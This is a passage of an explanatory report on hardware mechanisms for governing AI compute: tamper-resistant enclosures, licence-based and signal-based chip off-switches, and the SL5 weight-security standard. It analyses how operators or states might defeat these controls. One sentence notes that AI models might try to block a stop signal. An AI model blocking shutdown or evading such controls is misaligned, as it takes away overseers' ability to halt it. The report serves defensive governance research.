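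This is the insider problem from the bank modules on a larger scale. A custodian who copied a master key compromised one bank, but an engineer who leaked the firmware could undo the protection on every chip of that type while leaving the casings intact. Although a PUF protects a device-specific key well, it is a poor way to disable a device that can be restored with a file thousands of people may have worked on.

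### What to do after a break-in

If the aim is to protect weights, the response to tampering should erase all the keys and data in the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne add that somebody outside needs to find out about the tampering. Otherwise, the operator could repair the casing and put a compromised accelerator back into use. Each accelerator could regularly send a signal that all is well, and investigators would follow up if the signals stopped.

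To enforce rules about future use, the tamper response has to damage the accelerator permanently, because the accelerator might otherwise keep computing without its keys.

| Response | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Erase keys and data | Protects the weights, and a false alarm need not ruin the hardware | The accelerator may still be able to compute |
| Damage the chip with excess voltage | Requires no change to the main chip, so it suits existing designs | A false alarm destroys the chip |
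| Trip antifuses, tiny one-way switches inside the chip | Highly effective, according to Petrie and Aarne | The chip's designer has to build them in from the start, and a false alarm destroys the chip |
| Burn out the chip with a reactive material | Physically destroys critical parts | Still experimental, and it puts a heat source in every machine |

Based on the table, excess voltage seems the obvious choice for a first version and antifuses the better one in the long run. Antifuses spread through a chip would also be harder to disconnect than a separate circuit beside it. The reactive material seems hard to justify, especially to a data centre's insurer, while a purely electrical method is available.

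Permanent damage makes false alarms more expensive, but perhaps still affordable. At one false alarm a year per thousand accelerators, an operator would lose 0.1% of its stock annually. Petrie and Aarne guess that operators would typically tolerate an overall cost increase of 1 to 2%, and this loss would be well within that limit.

More seriously, false alarms may not be independent. If the cooling fails in a hall of 20,000 accelerators, all their temperature sensors could go off within a few minutes. A flexHEG would need to pause when it overheated, as the 4758 does, and reserve destruction for signs of a break-in that overheating can't produce. But attackers can use temperature too, so the designers could not ignore it.

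### Heat, cables and repairs

An HSM's casing is hard to adapt to an AI accelerator mostly because cooling and fast connections have to pass through it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls it "an outstanding challenge" to reconcile tamper protection with these needs at a reasonable price. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers, also lists robust protection against tampering among the open problems.

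Heat was already a constraint on the 4758. Nvidia's B200, which Petrie and Aarne used as their example in 2025, gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so a rack of 72 would have to remove up to about 86 kilowatts from the accelerators alone.

Designers could put the protective layer between the chip and its cooler. All the heat would then have to pass through the layer, so it would need to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well, leaving little room for several overlapping patterns of conductors.

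Alternatively, the cooler could go inside the enclosure, but then air or liquid has to get in and out. For air, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal-coated foam, which would let air through without leaving a straight path for a tool. Radio sensors could monitor the foam's shape. For liquid, pipes could pass through the wall, perhaps with a similar barrier inside them.

The liquid could also circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a separate loop at the wall. This looks like the neatest solution because no opening leads to the electronics. However, it puts more plumbing inside a sealed box that nobody is supposed to open, where a leak would be a serious problem. The newest systems already rely on liquid cooling, which should make this design easier than it would have been a few years ago.

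Cables cause a different problem, because every connection is a possible way into the enclosure and all data leaving through it needs to be encrypted. The 4758 needed only one cable, but an H100 exchanges about 900 GB of data per second with neighbouring accelerators and up to 128 GB per second with the wider network.

Petrie and Aarne estimate how much work that would be. Encrypting and authenticating a byte takes roughly 75 simple operations, and an H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ of them per second. For the links between accelerators, the share of the chip's capacity is

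(900 × 10⁹ × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%.

The figure would be about 0.5% for the slower network connection and 11% for the chip's own memory, which runs at 3,000 GB per second. The higher figure is a good reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure. Dedicated circuits could handle the encryption instead, and Nvidia has since added encryption between accelerators in its Blackwell chips, so this part of the problem is becoming easier.

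Repairs may be harder to deal with. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s stopped 466 times in 54 days, or more than eight times a day. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware faults. Technicians presumably didn't have to open a machine for every fault, but they must have for quite a few. Unlike an HSM's batteries, the parts that fail in an AI server can't all go outside the sealed core, because they include the accelerators.

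### A chip, a tray or a rack

The enclosure could go around one chip, a tray of several accelerators, or a whole rack. In Nvidia's NVL72 system, a tray holds four Blackwell accelerators and a rack holds 72. To compare the options, we assume that 2% of accelerators need a physical repair each year and that these failures are independent.

| | Chip | Tray | Rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in each enclosure | 1 | 4 | 72 |
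| Chance that at least one needs repair within a year | 2% | 8% | 77% |
| Enclosures to defeat to free 100,000 accelerators | 100,000 | 25,000 | About 1,400 |
| Dependence on the chip's designer | High | Moderate | Low |

A chip-sized enclosure has the smallest surface to defend. The manufacturer could add it early, so that the chip was already protected on its way to the data centre, and altering the chip's circuits would require very specialised equipment. But this design requires the most help from the chip's manufacturer and would take the longest to become available.

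A rack is easier to enclose because it comes in standard sizes and the enclosure doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip. The cables between its accelerators can also stay inside. But an attacker who breaches the enclosure reaches 72 accelerators, and a larger enclosure has more places for flaws. The repair figure is also a serious problem, since Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody could open an enclosure after it is sealed.

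One solution is to put spare accelerators in the rack. At a failure rate of 2% a year, about seven of the 72 would fail over five years. Seven spares would increase the number of accelerators by almost 10%. That is more than the 5% extra cost that Petrie and Aarne think might be acceptable to satisfy a regulation, but less than the 20% they allow for with high-level support. Other parts fail too, so the cost would be higher. Spares work better in some networks than others. In an NVL72, the accelerators connect through central switches, so the rest can keep working without a failed one. Google's TPUs connect in a grid, so the others have to route traffic around a failed one.

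A tray looks like the best compromise, and it has some precedent. Private Machines sells a complete server, the ENFORCER SRX1, with FIPS 140-2 level 4 certification and protection against hardware tampering, according to HashiCorp's *Private Machines*. Level 4 protection therefore isn't limited to small cards, though the same casing might not be able to cool four accelerators at 1,200 watts each.

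The designers could also use more than one layer. A chip-sized enclosure would protect the most important circuits, and an ordinary locked and monitored rack would make it harder to bring tools close to them. The largest enclosure can be the building itself, as in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), which proposes purpose-built sites to protect models from foreign governments.

### A mesh sensor for under ten euros

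Conducting meshes have traditionally required special materials and manufacturing processes, which is a problem when protecting hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Götte and Scheuermann (2026) found a way to use ordinary printed circuit boards instead. Their paper, *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry*, appeared in the journal of CHES, a leading conference on cryptographic hardware.

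The usual sensor measures the total resistance or capacitance of a mesh, so it can miss a small change at one point. Götte and Scheuermann's circuit sends a sharp electrical pulse into the mesh and times the echoes. Every bend and irregularity in the mesh affects the echoes, which together form a fingerprint. A cut or an added connection produces a new echo. Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026) explains that the system erases its data only after enough measurements in a row show a significant change, which should reduce false alarms from single odd readings.

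The prototype's components cost less than €10. Its timing is accurate to better than 200 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), a 25-fold improvement on earlier work. Signals on a circuit board travel at roughly half the speed of light, or about 3 cm in 200 picoseconds. Because an echo travels out and back, the circuit can distinguish features about 1.5 cm apart. By the same calculation, the earlier resolution was nearly 40 cm, longer than many of the devices that need protecting.

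Götte and Scheuermann tested several advanced attacks, including touching the mesh with a measuring probe and soldering tiny connections onto it. Their classifier, which decides whether a fingerprint has changed, missed none of these attacks.

This is an impressive result for the price, but it comes from a small number of samples tested in a laboratory. The project's published files, also titled *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry* (2026), include labels for about 120 test specimens, each a small board that plugs into the measuring circuit. Even if all 120 had been separate attacks and the classifier had caught every one, the true rate of missed attacks could be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence. An attack that worked one time in forty could still be worth trying for an operator with thousands of enclosures to practise on.

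Heat is the biggest question for a flexHEG. Hackaday reports that the circuit is sensitive enough to pick up changes in temperature. A payment terminal stays at about the same temperature all day, but an accelerator can go from nearly idle to more than a kilowatt in moments. Each swing would change the fingerprint of the mesh around it, and the classifier would have to distinguish that change from an attack. Götte and Scheuermann's experiments didn't involve an accelerator, a wall with coolant openings, or years of continuous use. Hackaday also reports that someone with great skill and custom equipment might still get past the sensor.

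The meshes in existing products are often fairly crude. Götte, also known as jaseg, examined about 30 devices that contain them and reported in a June 2026 talk, *Tamper-Sensing Meshes in the Wild*, that most had conductors and gaps of half a millimetre or more. Götte concludes that basic techniques, such as the printing process used for keyboard membranes, can produce a mesh at least as good as those in most devices. The mesh is therefore unlikely to make a flexHEG unaffordable; the cooling and repairs look more expensive.

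### How soon, and against whom

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs in large-scale use by 2027, because AI companies planned to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030 and might keep using them for years. Building the protection into new accelerators would take much longer. They estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change all the leading designs. Older accelerators would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier work, judging by how quickly Nvidia's stock of computing power has grown. The whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if it started in December 2026, it would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

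If growth in computing power slowed, older accelerators would stay useful for longer, so the wait would increase. An operator that wanted to avoid the new rules could also stockpile old accelerators in advance.

This is why Petrie and Aarne are so interested in adding parts to existing machines, which they think could take two to four years if it went smoothly. They propose a programme costing $10 million to $100 million, starting with a tamper-evident enclosure. They believe adapting existing methods to make this enclosure could take two to ten person-years.

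The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already recommended a staged approach in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report that Aarne co-wrote. The approach would begin with tamper evidence, which is suitable for owners who would cheat only in secret, and move on to stronger protection against owners who might defy the rules openly. Regulators would get something useful within a few years and learn from it, but the early versions would offer little protection when an operator has decided to ignore an order to stop, which is when a kill switch matters most.

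Petrie and Aarne give tamper resistance a lower priority in their programme partly because they expect companies to develop it anyway to protect model weights. They are probably right, and RAND's interest in secure data centres supports this expectation. But an AI company that pays for an enclosure will want its own staff to be able to open it, even as it protects against thieves. Turning that product into a flexHEG would mean removing the customer's ability to open it.

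TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware to protect weights and to stop people from disabling governance mechanisms on the chip, according to a job advertisement that jonathan h posted on LessWrong for the company. An existing flexHEG prototype measures an accelerator's power use, which helps with checking compliance with the rules but doesn't test the casing. No test results for a complete flexHEG enclosure appear to have come out in 2026. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, shares two authors with the flexHEG overview. It calls for a publicly backed research programme, which suggests that they don't expect companies to do all of the work on their own.

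Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the proposal is technically possible, though early versions may have to compromise on security. They say that the enclosure must resist highly motivated governments. Petrie and Aarne write that nation-state attackers "can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures", and they find it hard to estimate what it would cost such an attacker to compromise each additional device.

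That cost is what matters most for a kill switch that stops chips from computing. Suppose that, after a long research effort, a government could open each enclosure for $50,000. Stealing the weights from one machine would then cost very little. Freeing 100,000 accelerators would cost $5 billion if each had its own enclosure, which might well be more than they were worth. At the same price per enclosure, enclosing trays of four accelerators would cut the total to $1.25 billion, and enclosing racks of 72 would cut it to about $70 million, a small expense for a government that wants a frontier data centre.

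## Off-switches that need a fresh licence: a design with no secret to erase

An enclosure has to keep the operator away from the keys and circuits inside it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes an off-switch with no keys to hide. The AI accelerator would stop computing unless it kept receiving licences signed by an authoriser. Petrie, who also co-wrote the main flexHEG reports, doesn't specify who the authoriser would be, but suggests a national regulator or a group of countries.

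Thousands of small circuits called security blocks would be spread across the chip, and each would independently check for a licence. The authoriser would stop the chip by not issuing a fresh licence. Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown location, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet.

### From a random number to a halt

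Each block controls a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as sending a packet of data left or right according to the first digit of its address. The block also stores a usage allowance, which is the number of times it can still perform that operation. The cycle works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, every allowance is zero, so the chip can't do any useful work.
2. Each block generates a 128-bit random number. The chip collects these numbers and sends them to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
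3. If the authoriser approves, it signs each number with its private key. The result is a licence for one block.
4. The block checks the signature and confirms that the licence matches its current random number. If so, it increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts its part of the chip until another licence arrives.

Suppose a block routes a billion packets per second and the authoriser wants it to run for about 12 hours. The licence would have to add

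10⁹ × 43,200 = 4.32 × 10¹³ operations.

The allowance measures work, so the same licence would last a whole day on a chip that was busy half the time.

The random number prevents an operator from using one licence repeatedly. Petrie considers a million chips whose blocks each receive two licences a day for five years. With 10,000 blocks per chip, that makes about 3.65 × 10¹³ licences. (Petrie's calculation lists 1,000 blocks per chip, but the total fits 10,000.) There are 2¹²⁸ possible random numbers, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is

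3.65 × 10¹³ ÷ 3.4 × 10³⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁵.

An earlier version, proposed in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), would have used the chip's firmware. Petrie thought existing chips could perhaps support it within a year. The example licence allowed 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or about a week at 1.7 GHz. But operators could stockpile licences before a shutdown, and anyone able to sign new firmware could remove the mechanism. In the 2025 design, a firmware update can't change the blocks, and a licence works only with a number the block has just generated. The authoriser would presumably still have to limit how many licences it issued to a running chip, or the operator could build up a large allowance.

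The blocks also need to be inside the accelerator. A participant in the online discussion *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches* points out that a separate chip would have to send the accelerator a signal allowing it to run, and somebody could copy that signal. The participant independently suggests "toll units" that closely resemble Petrie's blocks.

### Nothing on the chip to steal

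A digital signature uses two keys. The authoriser signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. In Petrie's main design, the manufacturer builds the public key into each block's wiring. Someone who took the chip apart and read every transistor would learn only how to recognise a valid licence.

Petrie's chip therefore doesn't need the IBM 4758's membrane, sensors and battery to guard a secret. Technicians could open a server to repair it, and a cooling failure wouldn't erase anything. After a power cut, all the chips would need new licences, which would be a nuisance but do no lasting damage.

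An attacker would instead try to alter the chip so it runs without a licence. The blocks therefore have to resist changes to their circuits, and Petrie lists secure enclosures as one possible extra defence.

A random number also doesn't identify the chip that produced it. One of Petrie's alternative designs replaces the number with a unique block ID combined with a counter, which would let an authoriser tie each licence to a particular block. Even then, the licence wouldn't show what the chip was computing.

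The wiring also means that nobody can change the public key or the signature method after the chip leaves the factory. Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, a common method based on elliptic curves. If somebody learned to forge ECDSA signatures, every block that relied on them would accept forged licences.

That possibility became more pressing in December 2026. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quotes a US National Security Agency (NSA) warning about recent discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". AI companies had disclosed them to the government. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought.

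Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less certain, because the NSA's earlier guidance already favoured the same alternatives. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that officials see no immediate threat and argues that readiness is now best measured by the ability to change algorithms. Petrie's blocks would lack that ability whether Valsorda or Hurst is right.

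Petrie anticipates that a signature method might fail, and recommends including several kinds of block on each chip. Some would use signatures designed to resist quantum computers, and others would share a secret key with the authoriser. Another kind would use no cryptography. It would store 10,000 secret bits and require a licence to contain 50 of them that the block had chosen at random.

After about 100 licences over five years, an eavesdropper might know half the secret bits. Forging another licence would then take about 2²⁵ guesses, or just over a year at one guess per second. These alternatives are good protection against a mathematical breakthrough, but with the ones that use shared secrets, the chip once again holds a secret worth stealing.

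### Ten thousand small locks

Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie cites a compact elliptic-curve circuit with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, at about four transistors each, and rounds the total up to 40,000 transistors per block. For 10,000 blocks on a chip like the H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share is

(10,000 × 40,000) ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%.

An attacker usually needs to succeed only once to defeat a computer system's defences. Petrie argues that many independent blocks reverse this advantage, because the attacker has to get past every block without damaging the chip.

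If an attacker can disable each block with 99.9% reliability and one failure ruins the chip, the chance of disabling all 10,000 is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Even at 99.99%, the attacker would ruin nearly two chips out of three. Petrie also writes, less strictly, that an attacker would need to disable "the majority" of the blocks. The true number would depend on how well the chip could work with broken parts, and the attacker's odds would be much better if the chip could tolerate many of them.

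Petrie's main adversary is a secret project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. It could spend at most $100,000 on each chip, or $10 on each block. Blocks are so small that altering them individually would probably cost far more than $10 each. They would also sit next to the circuits they control, so a slightly misplaced cut could ruin the chip.

This argument works only if the attacker has to defeat the blocks separately. If all 10,000 contain the same design mistake, one exploit may unlock them all. Petrie therefore wants independently designed blocks and mathematical proofs that their logic is correct. A leaked signing key or a vendor that secretly weakened the design would also defeat every block at once.

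Petrie's design has not been prototyped or simulated. Ansari (2026) independently reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and rated hardware off-switches as still requiring research and development, meaning they are plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari also notes that the blocks would be spread across the chip and exposed, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

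Ansari thinks the budget of 40,000 transistors "appears tight" once designers add protection against power analysis and deliberately induced errors. Power analysis matters less for the main design, because checking a signature involves no secret, but the blocks with shared keys would need protection from it. All the blocks would need to resist induced errors. Even at three times the planned size, 10,000 blocks would take up only 1.5% of the chip. The harder task is probably fitting them into a commercial accelerator without slowing it down or introducing a fault that stops lawful customers from using it.

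### A signal to stop

Forzani's Princeton senior thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026), takes the opposite approach. The chip runs normally until a trusted monitor outside it signals it to stop or slow down.

The signal is a 64-byte encrypted message. A circuit looks for it in the data going to the chip's memory, at a point hidden from both the operating system and the AI model. The circuit then authenticates the message with a secret key stored on the chip and uses a counter to reject old messages.

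Forzani built the circuit at register-transfer level, a description of a chip's logic detailed enough for engineers to simulate before manufacturing. In tests on two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, it authenticated messages correctly, rejected replays and switched computing off and on as intended. Each check took about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a microsecond at typical GPU speeds. The circuit would take up less than one millionth of a GPU's area. On an 80-billion-transistor chip, that is equivalent to about two of Petrie's blocks.

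These results make Forzani's design more developed than Petrie's, though nobody has tested it on a manufactured chip or against tampering. Anyone who extracted the stored key could forge a signal to restart the chip, so Forzani's design has a greater need than Petrie's for a tamper response that erases keys.

An operator could also try to block the signal. Forzani experimented with hiding it in ordinary-looking sentences that the GPU would decode by running a language model. But statistical analysis could identify the sentences, and decoding them looked different from normal use of the model.

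In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose slowing an AI chip by restricting its memory system. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting a single memory resource to an eighth reduced performance on language-model work by up to 80%, while most of the other programs tested slowed far less. The model's work would then take up to five times as long, which would give people time to investigate but leave the model running. Ma and Forzani acknowledge that people or AI models may try to intercept or block a signal from outside, but they assume that nobody can alter the chip's hardware, which excludes an operator with a good laboratory.

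Stop signals and licences fail in opposite directions.

| Event | Chip that waits for a stop signal | Chip that needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| The operator blocks all messages | Keeps running | Halts when its allowance runs out |
| The network fails by accident | Keeps running | Halts if the fault outlasts its allowance |
| The authority decides to stop the chip | Stops almost as soon as the signal arrives | Can continue until its allowance runs out |
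| A thief copies the key | The thief can stop or restart the chip | The thief can keep the chip running |
| Somebody destroys every copy of the key | Nobody can stop the chip | Nobody can restart the chip after it halts |

Licences are clearly better against an operator that wants to keep its chips running, because blocking messages would also block the new licences the chips need. They are worse for a customer that depends on the chips and has a bad network connection. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup. But a three-day licence could let a dangerous model run at full speed for three more days. Using both licences and a stop signal seems sensible, since the signal would usually be faster and the licence would limit how long a chip could run if the signal never arrived.

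Licence messages could cause trouble in a data centre that limits outgoing data to protect its weights. Petrie estimates that a chip would need to send about 10 kB of random numbers, but 10,000 blocks would produce 160 kB. At 160 kB each, 100,000 chips would send out 16 GB in each round. Random numbers look much like encrypted data, so security staff would find it hard to check that nothing else was leaving with them.

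### The authoriser's key

The private key that signs licences is the most important secret in Petrie's scheme, and the people who guard it become insiders. If one of them copied it, they could sign unlimited licences for every chip with the matching public key, and nobody could revoke that public key because it would be part of the wiring. If somebody destroyed the private key and all its backups, every chip would eventually halt for good.

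An authoriser could also abuse its power without misusing the key, by refusing licences to a lawful company or a foreign country. Ansari considers this objection more political than technical, because many governments would not accept a remote switch controlled by a few chip-producing states.

Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places in case the original is destroyed, and using separate keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft. With 20 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 5% of the chips, but a thief might be able to take all 20 keys if they were stored in the same room. Each backup could also be stolen, so it needs almost as much protection as the original.

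Petrie's other main defence is to require a quorum of independent parties to sign each licence. In 2024, Petrie suggested that two-thirds of the approved regulators might be enough. Requiring all of them to sign would be risky. In 2025, the IACR, a group of academic cryptographers, had to cancel an election because counting the votes required keys from all three trustees and one had lost theirs, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The IACR then changed the requirement to any two of the three.

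Suppose each key holder has a 5% chance of losing a key and a 5% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others.

| Signatures required | Chance of losing the ability to issue licences | Chance that dishonest holders can issue them alone | Refusals needed to halt every chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 14% | 1 in 8,000 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 1 in 138 | 2 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.4% | 1 in 166,000 | 3 |

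Requiring five of seven signatures protects much better against key theft than requiring two of three, and slightly better against key loss. But it lets a minority of three holders shut down every chip by refusing to sign. If the holders are governments, three allies might well refuse together.

Ansari considers this kind of shared control over AI training speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and its designers would still have to decide who gets a key and what happens when a key holder doesn't respond.

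The number of licences makes a quorum harder to operate. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block needed two licences a day, they would require 20 billion signatures daily, or about 231,000 per second. ICANN's key ceremonies can produce months of signatures in advance, but an authoriser can't sign a licence until the block has generated its random number. Designers might reduce the load by letting one signature cover many blocks, but the chip would then need more complicated checks.

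People couldn't approve so many licences one by one. They would probably approve a list of chips and a set of rules, and have a computer request the signatures. A programmer who maintained that computer could add a chip to the list or remove one, and every block would treat the resulting licences, or the lack of them, as legitimate.

Petrie also recommends keeping the authoriser's keys in certified hardware security modules, so the design still relies on HSMs even though it avoids storing secrets on the chip. A few modules in the authoriser's guarded building are much easier to protect than a secret on every chip in the operator's data centre, but they would still sign any licence that a dishonest programmer's computer requested in the proper form.

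Who authorises the licence therefore matters at least as much as the hardware. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, design a system in which people affected by an AI agent contribute to a vote on whether it should keep running, and a signed licence puts the result into effect. They acknowledge that whoever holds the signing key is the real governing authority. They prefer a pause followed by a review to an instant kill switch, partly because companies would be more likely to accept it and partly to make manipulation harder. The vote isn't meant for catastrophic or irreversible harm, where they want safety limits set outside it to take priority.

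Petrie argued in 2024 that chip manufacturers probably shouldn't decide who gets a licence, because they might approve one to avoid bad publicity. The "toll unit" proposal would give Nvidia that role, with customers paying for each further batch of computation. Nvidia would then have a commercial reason to make the mechanism secure, but also to keep licensing any customer that paid.

### Weights that have already left

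Halting licensed chips wouldn't stop a thief from running copied weights on a few chips without off-switches. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that AI chips already in circulation will keep working for a long time, even if every new one includes controls. Licences would do more to stop someone from training a new frontier model, which takes far more chips.

Partial restrictions would be even less effective against copied weights. O'Gara and colleagues mention that an expired licence might reduce a chip's capacity instead of shutting it down. Ansari cites a RAND scheme in which performance falls to 1%. At that level, 100,000 chips would still have the computing power of 1,000 unrestricted ones, enough to run many copies of a model slowly.

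Halting the chip doesn't protect the weights stored on it either. Petrie's blocks stop the chip from computing but don't erase its memory, so readable weights could stay there for as long as the power is on. To deny an operator access to the weights, an authoriser would need a separate system for controlling and erasing keys.

Petrie suggests that future licences could allow a chip to run only particular weights or approved workloads. This might stop a licensed chip from running a stolen model, but each chip would first need a reliable way to identify the model it is running, and the current blocks can only count operations.

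## The SL5 draft standard: protecting weights from insiders with buildings, vetting and hardware

FlexHEG enclosures and licence-checking chips are still proposals. An AI company that wants to protect its weights sooner can put its accelerators in a guarded building, control who goes in and limit how much data comes out. Intelligence agencies already protect secrets in a similar way, and a group of security specialists has drafted a standard for doing the same with model weights.

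The standard aims at Security Level 5 (SL5), a term from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). That report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, defines five levels by which attackers a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Not specified |
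| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

Level 3 covers an employee who steals weights out of resentment. At level 5, the employee may be working for a foreign state that can pay, equip and threaten them.

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and recommended developing devices like HSMs with an interface designed for AI. Such a device would presumably answer prompts without releasing the weights.

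In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues turned SL5 into a list of controls in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort to enable AI companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and adding new features to chips. Contributors include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as Davidad, who proposed flexHEGs.

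The SL5 draft standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge. They can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, using infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The likely target is an AI company that has almost automated its own research.

### What the accelerators would need

The draft treats the host, the ordinary computer that an accelerator is plugged into, as a possible enemy. Weights should arrive encrypted, become readable only inside the accelerator, and be encrypted again before anything leaves. For this, each accelerator needs:

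- a root of trust, a small component with an identity key from the factory, which lets the chip check its firmware and sign attestations;
- a store for cryptographic keys that the host can't read;
- memory that the accelerator can close to the host, even if an attacker has full control of the host;
- encryption on its links to other accelerators;
- a check that all code has a valid signature before it runs;
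- tamper protection for the compute cores and memory, where the weights have to be readable.

Thiergart and colleagues judge that current commercial chips fall short, partly because Nvidia's Blackwell relies on the host's processor to protect memory and check code, and partly because vendors exclude physical attacks.

Current chips also can't prevent what the draft calls composition attacks, in which someone combines several permitted operations to get data out. Bond and Anderson extracted PINs from the bank modules in much the same way.

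Thiergart and colleagues see two promising solutions. The first is to have the accelerator's firmware check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. The second is for the company to run only large, ready-made combinations of operations, after verifying that they can't leak data either alone or together. The second wouldn't require the chip vendor's help, but it could complicate the company's own software.

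The vendor has to add most of the other features before sending the design for manufacture, so an AI company that wants them in 2029 needs to be negotiating now.

### Tamper protection without compulsory erasure

The main tamper control, SR-9, requires "comprehensive tamper protection" for accelerators that work directly with protected weights. The protection must cover every place where confidential data is readable, but the company chooses the mechanisms after assessing its own risks. The "response mechanisms may include zeroization of sensitive data", so the draft allows accelerators to erase their keys after a break-in but doesn't require it.

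Oddly, the draft is stricter about network equipment than about accelerators. Devices that encrypt traffic between sites must have FIPS 140-3 certification at level 3 or above, so they must erase their readable keys if someone opens a cover. A company could comply even if its accelerators don't erase their keys, although the accelerators hold the readable weights.

This is probably because companies can already buy certified encryptors, whereas nobody sells a frontier accelerator with an HSM's tamper response. Making erasure compulsory from a fixed date would still be useful, because vendors would then have a reason to develop it.

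RAND's 2024 list of measures for SL5 also includes an "irrecoverable key policy", which rules out any other way of retrieving a key. That would remove the backups that could undo a kill switch, but it would also make false alarms permanent. Version 0.1 of the standard has no equivalent.

A related control, SR-9(1), extends tamper protection back to the chip's design and manufacture. Someone who alters a chip at the factory could install a back door that bypasses every other protection. The buyer is supposed to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, and to inspect critical hardware with methods such as X-rays.

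These checks should catch counterfeits and crude alterations, but a dishonest vendor could be much harder to detect. The accelerators accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that whoever can change the firmware can disable the memory protection and attestation.

The draft puts two network encryptors from different suppliers in series, so that if one has a back door, the other still encrypts the traffic. Adding a second supplier's chip wouldn't protect the weights from a back door in an accelerator, because each accelerator has to read the weights it computes with.

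### Rooms, escorts and pairs

The SL5 network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks for the machines that work directly with the weights. Each enclave must fit inside one facility and run only software that staff have tested and signed. Engineers can't write and try out code inside an enclave, so most research takes place in the wider SL5 network.

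The whole network must be in rooms built to the US intelligence community's rules for handling secret information. The rooms generally have no windows, and people enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an authorised person. Wireless devices are forbidden. Inside the enclaves, shielded racks weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

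The room does much the same job as an HSM's case, but more slowly. The rules give guards five minutes to respond to an alarm if secret material is out in the open, and 15 if it is locked away. An intruder with the right equipment could do a lot in five minutes, so guards are a poor substitute for automatic erasure.

The draft also sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. All employees fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and the company checks them again every 13 to 18 months, depending on their level. People at the third level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. The company interviews people at the top two levels and their referees. The custodians of the weights are at the fifth level and also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

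Only people at the fifth level can enter the secure rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must always be present. A visiting repair technician needs a fifth-level escort throughout. This escort is a big improvement on the poorly paid guard who watched a bank's maintenance engineer, but might still not recognise a harmful repair.

Dual authorisation applies a similar rule to commands. Two people have to approve sensitive operations on the weights or their keys, and at least one of them must be a fifth-level custodian. The system can enforce this by splitting a secret between them, as banks did with their master keys.

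NIST's general guidance suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder. Suppose a site has 30 custodians, two of whom are secretly working together, and picks one pair at random each day. The chance of picking those two is 1 in 435 on any given day, but over a year it rises to

1 − (434/435)³⁶⁵ ≈ 57%.

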